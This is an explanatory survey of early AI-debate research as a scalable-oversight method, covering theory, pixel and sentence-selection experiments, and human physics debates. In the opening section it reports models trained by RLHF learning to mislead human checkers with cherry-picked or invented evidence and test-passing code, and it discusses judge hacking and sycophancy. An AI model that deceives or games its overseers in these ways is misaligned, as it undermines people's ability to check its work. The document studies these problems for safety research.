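# The first experiments on AI debate, and why they needed models able to argue

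## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the claim to be tested

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train models. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

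### The trouble with approval

Developers already train chatbots on human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. This removes the need for a formula that defines a good answer, but it relies on raters to recognise one. When they cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards convincing answers even if they are wrong.

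Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval and correctness can differ. They used a standard RLHF method to train small language models on programming problems and on questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. People then had ten minutes to check a program, or three minutes to check an answer against the text. After the models were trained, these checkers approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often and answers 6 to 9 points more often, while the share of correct work barely changed. They also accepted more of the wrong work. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests a hurried checker tends to try.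 Checkers with more time would presumably have caught more of this, but scalable oversight is concerned with work that people could not check adequately in any realistic amount of time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how RLHF increases one kind of error, agreement with a user's false belief. An idealised RLHF run multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If answers that agree with the false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it, even gentle optimisation makes agreement more common. The optimisation amplifies a bias that comes from raters who preferred to hear that they were right.

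Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by considering tasks that are progressively harder for a person to supervise. In the easiest, such as sorting pictures, the person can demonstrate the right behaviour. In harder tasks, the person can't do the task but can judge the result. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In still harder tasks, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point it out. That criticism may also be mistaken, and then something has to point out the mistake. A debate is an exchange of this kind that continues until the judge has enough to decide.

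### The game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

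The 2018 paper gives a sample instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would train one model to argue both sides through self-play, as they train programs for Go, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, the debate is optional, and the model can stop at step 2 and just give its answer.

Whether debate produces honest models depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater trying to win does best by telling the truth. They also hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that ordinary training will find such an equilibrium. They say that the central claim may hold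 in some settings and fail in others, and that experiments are needed to find out.

These rules don't require a debater to lie, but experimenters usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The 2018 paper justifies this on the grounds that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would adopt it.

### Why a short debate might be enough

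Suppose a person asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. The person cannot tell from that answer alone whether somewhere better exists. Bob says Bali, and the person leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them has nothing more to say that could change the person's mind.

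The complete case would also cover the beaches, the time of year, Hawaii, every objection to each of these and every reply to each objection. That tree of arguments is far too large to read, so the debate follows a single path through it. The path can stand for the tree because each debater picks the strongest reply available at every turn. If Bob's best objection to Alaska fails, the judge can infer that his weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess a single move by a Go master can still count the score at the end and learn something about who played better. Debate also needs a rule that would be odd between people, which is that a debater who changes position loses. If Alice answers "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she has conceded. The judge's inference also depends on how well the debaters argue. If Bob overlooks his best objection, the judge learns nothing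 about Alaska.

Irving and colleagues make the point exact with prime numbers. Let the question be how many primes there are below some very large number. The judge can add, and can test one number for primality, but cannot test them all. Alice states a total, and then must state how much of it falls in each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong as well. Bob names the wrong half, Alice splits that half in turn, and so on. Here is the game for the numbers 0 to 15, which contain six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), when Alice falsely claims seven:

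| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds 3 × 5, and Bob wins. However Alice splits her false total, at least one half must contain an error. If the total had been true, she could have split it truthfully every time and left Bob nothing to attack. Narrowing 16 numbers down to one takes four halvings, a million takes about 20, and 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100. This saves work only for the judge, because Bob has to be able to do the counting that the judge cannot in order to know which half is wrong.

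### What the theory covers

Irving and colleagues' general result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. They show that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast (polynomial-time) judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Without a debate, the same kind of judge checking a single answer can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The result assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models will do.

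*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) argues that the judge needs to read very little of such a debate. For a question n bits long, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only as the logarithm of n, and the paper puts it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out an entire computation with every intermediate value, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge looks up that step and the values that went into it. Most of what the judge reads is the address of the step. These debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models show anything similar.

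*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) had already reached a less optimistic conclusion. In its toy model, the world is a long list of facts. Each debater reveals one fact per round and cannot misreport it, and the judge updates on the evidence from correct prior probabilities. Even so, a debate of N rounds is sure to favour the truth only when the question depends on no more than N facts. With one more fact, the error can be as large as possible. If the answer is yes only when all K conditions hold, the honest debater has to show all K of them, while the liar can just reveal unrelated facts. Some questions stay open to the end because the last unrevealed fact could flip the answer. A liar can also stall until the judge runs out of patience, by raising unlikely problems that each take the honest debater a round or more to explain away.

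Four rounds were enough for sixteen numbers because Alice had to commit to claims about whole ranges, which Bob could attack. The debaters in the toy model, by contrast, can only point at facts. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims and the commitments they create are probably critical to debate, and that debaters therefore need a language rich enough to express them. This is a theoretical reason, besides convenience, for wanting debaters that can talk.

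Later theorists dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power and found the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long, wrong arguments whose faulty step neither debater can point to. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that deals with them for a restricted class of questions. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). If Bob checks one paper at random from her two thirds, his chance of catching a false report is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four. A handful of such checks will probably expose her. But if Alice reports support from 50 papers out of 99, a single false report could change the answer, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets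 Bob win by showing that her case is this fragile. When the case is less fragile, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, the judge in the proof is an oracle that the debaters consult on small questions, and its answers define what is correct.

### Why the matter needs experiments

Real debaters do not play optimally. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLMs are large language models), point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. It may never converge. Irving and colleagues imagined a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that the first to lie again wins. Their proposal also requires the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute.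 Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat learning as a separate problem, because a winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. They construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Real judges also make mistakes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate that follows one path may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In its plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI acknowledges that people may turn out to be poor judges even of the simplest disputed facts. Lechner and colleagues show that even occasional errors need not average out harmlessly over many debates. On some problems, the best learner succeeds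 after d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying still, because a debater can learn the pattern. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right.

### Measures and baselines

The experiments mainly measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Most studies offer two answers, so guessing scores 50%. To interpret an accuracy of 80% after a debate, we need to know how accurate the judge would have been without it. The simplest comparison is with direct answering, in which the judge answers without help from debaters (some papers call this judge "naive").

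The other common baseline is consultancy, which keeps an expert but removes the opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF. One expert argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. In their version, the consultant gets twice the space of a single debater, so the judge sees the same amount of argument per round in both formats. Consultancy isolates what the opponent adds, but it is a weak baseline because a perfectly persuasive consultant would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate's wins over consultancy therefore prove less than they seem to. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "open" consultancy, in which the expert defends its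 own answer, right or wrong.

An experiment also needs debaters with some advantage over the judge. In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most things, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters more information than the judge instead of relying on them to reason better. In this setup, called an information gap, the debaters see a text or image that the judge cannot see. In the text version, they can often show the judge verified quotes, which are passages that software has confirmed are in the hidden text. The judge can then trust the wording of a quote, but not necessarily the debater's interpretation of it. An information gap is easy to set up, but it makes improvements in accuracy harder to interpret. Accuracy may rise simply because the debaters revealed the decisive passage, even if the judge is no better at weighing arguments.

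The alternative is a capability gap, in which the judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters are better at the task. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues paired a debater that solves 62.5% of them alone with a judge that solves 12.5%. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally use capability gaps, because superhuman systems are likely to surpass people in reasoning and skill, not only in access to documents. Direct answering is also a harder baseline to beat here, since the judge already has all the information needed to find the answer.

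### What "capable enough" could mean

Irving and colleagues put off debates in ordinary language because the dialogue models of 2018 were far below human level. Their first test instead used debaters that revealed single pixels of an image. The claim that debate had to wait for capable models could mean several things, and testing each would require different evidence.

The claim could mean that debate needs models able to produce coherent arguments. A debater has to understand what its opponent said, respond to it, and stay consistent with its own earlier statements. A model that cannot follow the step from Bali to passports cannot take part in the debate.

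On a stricter reading, the experiments need models that lie and rebut well enough for the results to be informative. If a model lies clumsily, the judge can spot the lie without help from an opposing debater, so consultancy looks safe and debate looks unnecessary. If the honest debater misses an easy rebuttal, debate fails because of a weakness that better models would not have. Michael and colleagues suspected in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might still be worse than people at both deception and argument. Training for truthfulness also makes models less likely to lie, even when an experiment requires it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had to require each debater to keep to a consistent line, because they feared that both would otherwise end up defending the same position in different words.

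It could also mean models that are better than the judge at the task in question. Two debaters who argue well but count primes no better than the judge can't help the judge with a question about primes. Researchers can check whether a debater is better than the judge before any debate, by giving both the same problems separately or by testing which of them is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

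A model can be capable in one of these respects and not in another. A search program that picks pixels may be very good at misleading a judge without using language. A fluent chatbot may write well-formed arguments about a mathematics problem that it understands no better than its judge does. A model that can read a story hidden from its judge knows more than the judge but may still argue badly.

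## Experiments without free language: pixels and selected sentences

When Irving and colleagues put off debates in ordinary language, they noted that researchers had trouble even evaluating open-ended dialogue models. In their announcement of the 2018 paper, they wrote that "today's natural language modeling is insufficient for this task". In 2022, the interviewer in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, was still asking how to get language models to the stage where they could usefully debate. Irving discussed three projects that might help: using language models to find flaws in themselves, getting them to support their claims with citations, and working out how uncertain they should be about their answers.

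The first experiments therefore used no language and relied instead on an information gap. Even the simplest program that can see a whole image has an advantage over a judge that sees six of its pixels.

### The digit game

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The full image stands for everything that the debaters know, and each revealed pixel stands for a point in an argument. The game runs as follows:

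1. Before any debate, the researchers train the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from six non-black pixels picked at random. They train another judge on four pixels.
2. The honest player claims the true digit and the liar claims a different one.
3. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until the judge has six (or four). A player can choose a misleading pixel but cannot alter it.
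4. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score. The player whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores do not count.

The judge's training ends before the debates begin. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels for the debated images, and debate is supposed to work without them.

A program called Monte Carlo tree search, rather than a trained model, chooses the debaters' pixels. Before each move it tries out 10,000 possible continuations, focusing on the moves that look promising, and uses the judge network to score how each continuation ends. It then plays the move it explored most. Because the search can query the judge without limit, even on test images, these debaters come much closer to the theory's optimal play than a trained model would.

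In one sample game, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest player answers with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have no strokes, and the judge chooses 5.

This table gives the results, including a version without declared claims, in which the judge picks from all ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one:

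| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no declared claims | Honest wins, declared claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

### What the headline compares

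The paper's abstract reports that debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, but the two figures in each pair measure different tasks. With random pixels, the judge has to pick the right digit out of ten, while in a debate with declared claims it only has to rank the right digit above one named rival.

The scoring makes up for some of this. The researchers played nine games for every image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. (They averaged three runs of each game to reduce noise in the search. Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.) If the judge saw the same pixels in all nine games, winning them all would be as hard as picking the right digit out of ten. But the honest player can reveal different pixels in each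 game. It can show the stroke that rules out a 6 when the liar claims 6, and another stroke when the liar claims 3, so it never needs one set of pixels that rules out every wrong digit.

The version without declared claims gives a fair comparison, because the judge chooses among ten digits both with and without a debate. Debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. These gains are still substantial, given that a player trying to mislead the judge picked half of the pixels.

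A liar who has not declared a claim can push the judge towards an 8, then switch to a 3 if the honest player blocks the 8. When the liar has to declare a claim in advance, that option is gone, and the honest player gains 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Irving and colleagues take this as an illustration of why short debates can work, because fixing the claim in advance reduces the number of arguments that the debate has to cover.

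The order of play also matters much less when the players declare their claims. As a rule of thumb for spotting an unreliable debate, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order and seeing how much the result changes. In their model, a large advantage for whoever speaks last means that the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The four-pixel game without declared claims does badly on this test. The honest player wins 68.4% of the time when it moves last but 51.0% when the liar does, which is hardly better than the judge does on random pixels. With declared claims, the gap shrinks from 17.4 points to 2.9.

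### Why the liar chose 8 and 9

The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, while the liar's successes were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where other digits have them, so almost any lit pixel of a 5 also fits an 8. The honest player knows the answer and searches as hard as the liar does, but it cannot show the best evidence against an 8, which would be a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

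### Adding a lone expert

The 2018 experiment compared debate with randomly picked pixels but not with consultancy, so it cannot show what the opponent contributed. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds consultancy as a baseline. It divides each image into 36 cells and lets the judge see four. An agent names a class for the image and then reveals cells to support it. In consultancy the agent picks all four cells, and in debate an opponent picks two of them to weaken the agent's case. The agent can name any class, and it chooses the one it can best persuade the judge to accept. The main measure is how often that class is correct.

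The rerun first used a judge like the one from 2018, which had learned from random cells and then stayed fixed. Besides MNIST, it covered FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs):

| Images | Judge alone, four random cells | Judge alone, averaged over every possible set of four cells | Consultancy | Debate, one cell per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
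| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

Debate beats consultancy by about 5 to 7 points, but it does only about as well as the method in the third column, which uses no expert. That method shows the weak judge each of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells and averages its opinions. The consultant does worse because it searches for the rare sets of cells that fool the judge, a very simple form of judge hacking. When the experimenters weakened the consultant by making its choice of cells more random, its answers became more accurate. An opponent seems to help mainly by keeping the game away from those rare sets.

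Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when the experimenters trained new judges on cells that the agents had selected and told them which class the agent had named. On MNIST, the agent was then right 94.4% of the time in consultancy. In debates where the agent picked two cells and the opponent then picked two, it was right between 93.4% and 94.1% of the time, depending on the scoring rule. When they alternated single cells, it was right 88% to 89% of the time. The 2018 judge treated its pixels as if they had been selected at random, so some of debate's apparent benefit in these games may come from using a judge that did not account for how the agents chose them.

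This does not transfer directly to harder questions. Random cells of a picture usually suggest the right class, but a few random lines of a book rarely answer a question about it, so averaging would be a much weaker alternative for such questions.

In the same rerun, the agents could also attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal substitute for language, and the judge was free to learn what the signals meant. Accuracy changed by about one point at most. The agents mostly used the signals to repeat the claim the judge already had. The post suggests that arguments will probably add little in this kind of game because a judge with few pixels and plenty of computing power can work out for itself what the pixels imply. Arguments should help more when the judge has the evidence but cannot work through it all.

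### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues thought that debates about more complex images would probably need language or common sense, so their next game used people in all three roles. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One debater has to argue for the wrong animal. Both can say anything, true or false, and can draw rectangles that appear to the judge on a blank background. Each can also reveal a single pixel, which the software guarantees is genuine.

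The threat of revealing a single pixel discourages false claims. If Alice says that a certain spot is green and it is not, Bob can reveal that pixel and expose her. If he leaves the claim alone, the judge can assume that the spot is green. Alice can therefore describe many pixels truthfully without revealing any of them.

In the paper's example, Alice honestly argues that the image shows a cat and says a small rectangle marks its green eye. Bob, who argues for a dog, cannot admit that this is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is one of the blades. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything said so far. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

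Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found that the honest player usually won. They did not report how many games they played, and they left formal experiments for later. They also had to slow down the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance, since people find it hard to invent a detailed false picture quickly. Part of the honest player's advantage may therefore come from a human limitation that a model might not share, since a model might be able to invent a complete imaginary dog before the debate starts.

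One early player came away more optimistic about debate but found single pixels much less useful than expected. No single pixel can show that an animal has whiskers, for instance. If a cat had dark fur, a liar could say that a patch of its chest was the nose, and both debaters would agree on the colour of every pixel in it. The judge got most of the information from the rectangles instead. Once the debaters had marked the eyes and the nose, the judge could often identify the animal from the shape of its face.

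The same player once argued that an animal had to be a cat because dogs do not have tortoiseshell coats. That was true, but a judge who knew little about animals might have accepted an invented fact just as readily, and no pixel could have shown that it was false. The guarantee covers only what is in the picture, not the general knowledge that connects the picture to the answer, and disputes about most serious questions depend heavily on such knowledge.

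### Sentences in place of pixels

Irving and colleagues also proposed a text version of the game, in which only one word of a hidden Wikipedia page could be revealed. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built something similar with whole sentences. They mainly wanted to find evidence for answers, but note that this can be seen as a form of debate. Their strongest agents used BERT, a language model that can score text but was not built to write it. An agent could argue only by selecting sentences from a passage.

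The questions came from two sets of English reading exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages with four possible answers to each question, and DREAM has dialogues with three possible answers. Teachers had written the wrong answers to be plausible, which turned out to be essential. In early trials on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short phrases in a passage, the agents could convince the judge only of the correct answer, so researchers could learn little about debate from those trials.

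Perez and colleagues first trained a judge model to answer questions from full passages. They then gave each possible answer its own agent, which looks for the sentence that most raises the judge's confidence in that answer when the judge sees only that sentence from the passage. Some agents test every sentence on the judge. Others learn to predict a sentence's effect, and they can be trained without anyone knowing the correct answer.

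To see whether the chosen sentences would also sway people, the researchers took 100 questions from each exam set and collected five human responses for each question, answer and agent. The participants saw the question, the possible answers and one sentence. The table shows how often they chose the answer that the sentence was meant to support, using the agent that was most persuasive overall on each exam set:

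| What people saw | RACE, right answer supported | RACE, wrong answer supported | DREAM, right answer supported | DREAM, wrong answer supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Sentence chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Sentence chosen by the agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 79.4% | 38.7% |

On RACE, a single sentence from the passage raised the share of people who chose a given wrong answer from 15.8% to 31.1%. The agents picked such sentences about as well as the people they were compared with. Right answers were still much easier to support than wrong ones.

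The agents that learned to predict the judge persuaded people more often than those that tested every sentence on it. On RACE, people chose the answer an agent was supporting 42.0% of the time with the best learned agent and 38.4% with the agent that tested sentences directly on the same judge. Perez and colleagues suspect that direct search sometimes finds sentences that exploit a quirk of the judge model and that a person would not regard as evidence. In one case, a search agent swayed the judge model towards a wrong name for a Chinese tower with a sentence that did not support the name.

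### When the agents compete

These single-sentence tests resemble consultancy because people hear from only one side. Perez and colleagues also let the agents compete. Each agent contributed a sentence for its own answer, and the judge read all the sentences together.

One RACE question asks what causes many big fires. The correct answer, based on the passage, is carelessness, but the passage also mentions a lighted cigarette, a bottle lying on dry grass and fires that start on their own. Each agent found a sentence that, read alone, led people to choose that agent's answer. People who read all four sentences together chose carelessness.

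Across the 100 questions from each set, people who read only the competing agents' sentences did fairly well:

| What people read | Accuracy on RACE | Accuracy on DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Competing agents, weakest to best | 65.7–73.2% | 70.0–83.8% |
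| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

With the agents' help, people read about 3 sentences instead of 18 on RACE, and 2 instead of 12 on DREAM. The relevant baseline is the set of sentences most similar to the question, which a simple program can find without favoring any answer. The best competing agents beat this baseline by 3.5 points on RACE and 4.7 on DREAM, but the weakest fell well short of it. The best agent also differed between the two exam sets, and choosing it after seeing the results of 100 questions overstates the method's benefit, so these gains are weak evidence that competition itself helped.

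On DREAM, the agent using the larger version of BERT persuaded people most often, but people answered less accurately when its copies competed (75.0%) than when copies of the agent using the smaller version did (83.8%). The larger model was better at supporting wrong answers and slightly worse at supporting right ones.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether competing agents could help a judge model with harder material than it had trained on. They trained a judge on passages averaging 10 sentences and tested it on passages averaging 30. Its accuracy was 44.1% with the full passage, 44.7% with randomly chosen sentences and up to 50.2% with sentences chosen by competing agents. A judge trained on passages of every length scored 60.0%. In another test, a judge trained on middle-school questions answered high-school questions with 50.7% accuracy from the full passage and 53.0% from the agents'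 sentences. The agents gave these weak judges some help, although simple word-matching agents did as well as BERT on the long passages.

### No false statements to detect

In the digit game, the only false thing a player can present is its label. The judge compares two scores that it computes from genuine pixels, rather than evaluating the label as a statement. In the reading experiments, every sentence comes word for word from the passage. A debater in either setting can mislead only by choosing what to show. People did make false statements in the cat-or-dog game.

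These experiments therefore could not test whether a judge can recognise a false statement made by a model, or whether an opposing model would notice it and explain it well enough. Kovařík and Carey leave false statements out of their toy model on the grounds that lying never benefits a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and penalise it. That is reasonable for the colour of a pixel, but for a long argument about medicine or software, it assumes much of the central claim that debate experiments are meant to test.

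Other researchers raised the problem within months. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the digit results promising, but asked whether lying would still be harder than telling the truth when no one can easily check the facts. It also asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. Later studies with language models kept part of the old guarantee by letting debaters include verified quotes, but the debaters could write anything around them.

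## People as debaters: physics questions and short written arguments

In 2018, only people could lie in ordinary language and respond when an opponent challenged the lie. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that researchers use people in all three roles, two as debaters and one as judge, instead of waiting for models to catch up. Developers would later apply the lessons to debates between models. The method resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, except that everyone would know the debaters were people.

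### What human debaters can stand in for

The proposal focused mainly on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and biases. A judge who can follow an argument and drops a bias once someone points it out should reach better answers than they would alone, while one who welcomes statements that confirm a prejudice would get more of them. If so, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold most people are on.

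A good test has to meet several conditions. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge. The full case for the right answer must be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise the honest debater could write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. In a 2018 talk about the same research, Askell pointed out that some of these conditions conflict. For example, debaters who know far more than the judge are scarce, which makes it hard to collect enough data. ESSEC Metalab, a research group at a French business school, later noted that language models had removed this obstacle, because experimenters no longer had to hire experts.

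How people debate is only a partial guide to how models would. The aim is to learn whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and a few dozen debates cannot rule out that someone will find a better way to lie. Experts may have practised only telling the truth, and human liars may be slow to invent details, as in the cat-or-dog game. An honest win is therefore fairly weak evidence about AI. A win for the liar is more informative, because a more capable model could presumably mislead the judge in the same way.

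Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates on theoretical computer science. In the first, a layperson helped the debaters produce a transcript for other laypeople to judge. Even this layperson believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater did not know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

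### Debates about physics

OpenAI put the proposal into practice in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and then melts into that much water.) The judge saw the same question as the debaters but understood less physics, so these debates relied on a capability gap. The team had also tried debates about hidden texts, but settled on physics because it forces debaters to use concepts unfamiliar to the judge.

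At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to compare the accuracy of many online judges with that of judges who had no help and judges who read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, much as in consultancy. The team dropped this plan when the debates failed to work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. It then set a stricter target, which was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so a small improvement over a baseline would not be enough.

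In free text, the liar could usually avoid committing to a clear answer. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The liar pretended not to understand, asked for a definition and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Liars also did well by setting the terms of the discussion first. They broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true.

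The team responded with a structured format:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four short claims.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection it receives.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

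This format also exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one of the team's examples, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent disputes the first range, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Either answer is defensible alone, because "between" may or may not include the end points, but the liar has counted 5 twice. The splitting game from 2018 catches a false total only if the claims keep the same meaning from one round to the next.

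The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a claim. The copy does not know which half the debate will examine next, so it cannot pick the more convenient meaning of "between". If different copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

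People were a poor substitute for models in that they could not easily be copied. The team had to improvise by letting debaters go back and replay a debate after an unexpected answer, or by questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, list the problems they encountered and how they changed the rules in response:

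| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The liar dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Structured rounds, each about one disputed claim |
| The liar's claims are all correct but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| It is unclear what makes a claim "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| The liar changes what a word means between rounds | Cross-examination |
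| The liar keeps returning to the same question | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overstated probabilities win more often than accurate ones | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
| The honest debater knows that two claims cannot both be true, but not which is false | Debaters give the probability of one claim on the assumption that the other is true |
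| Judges are careless | A screening test of attention and critical reasoning |
| The wording of a physics question is unclear | Someone who has not seen the debate explains the wording |

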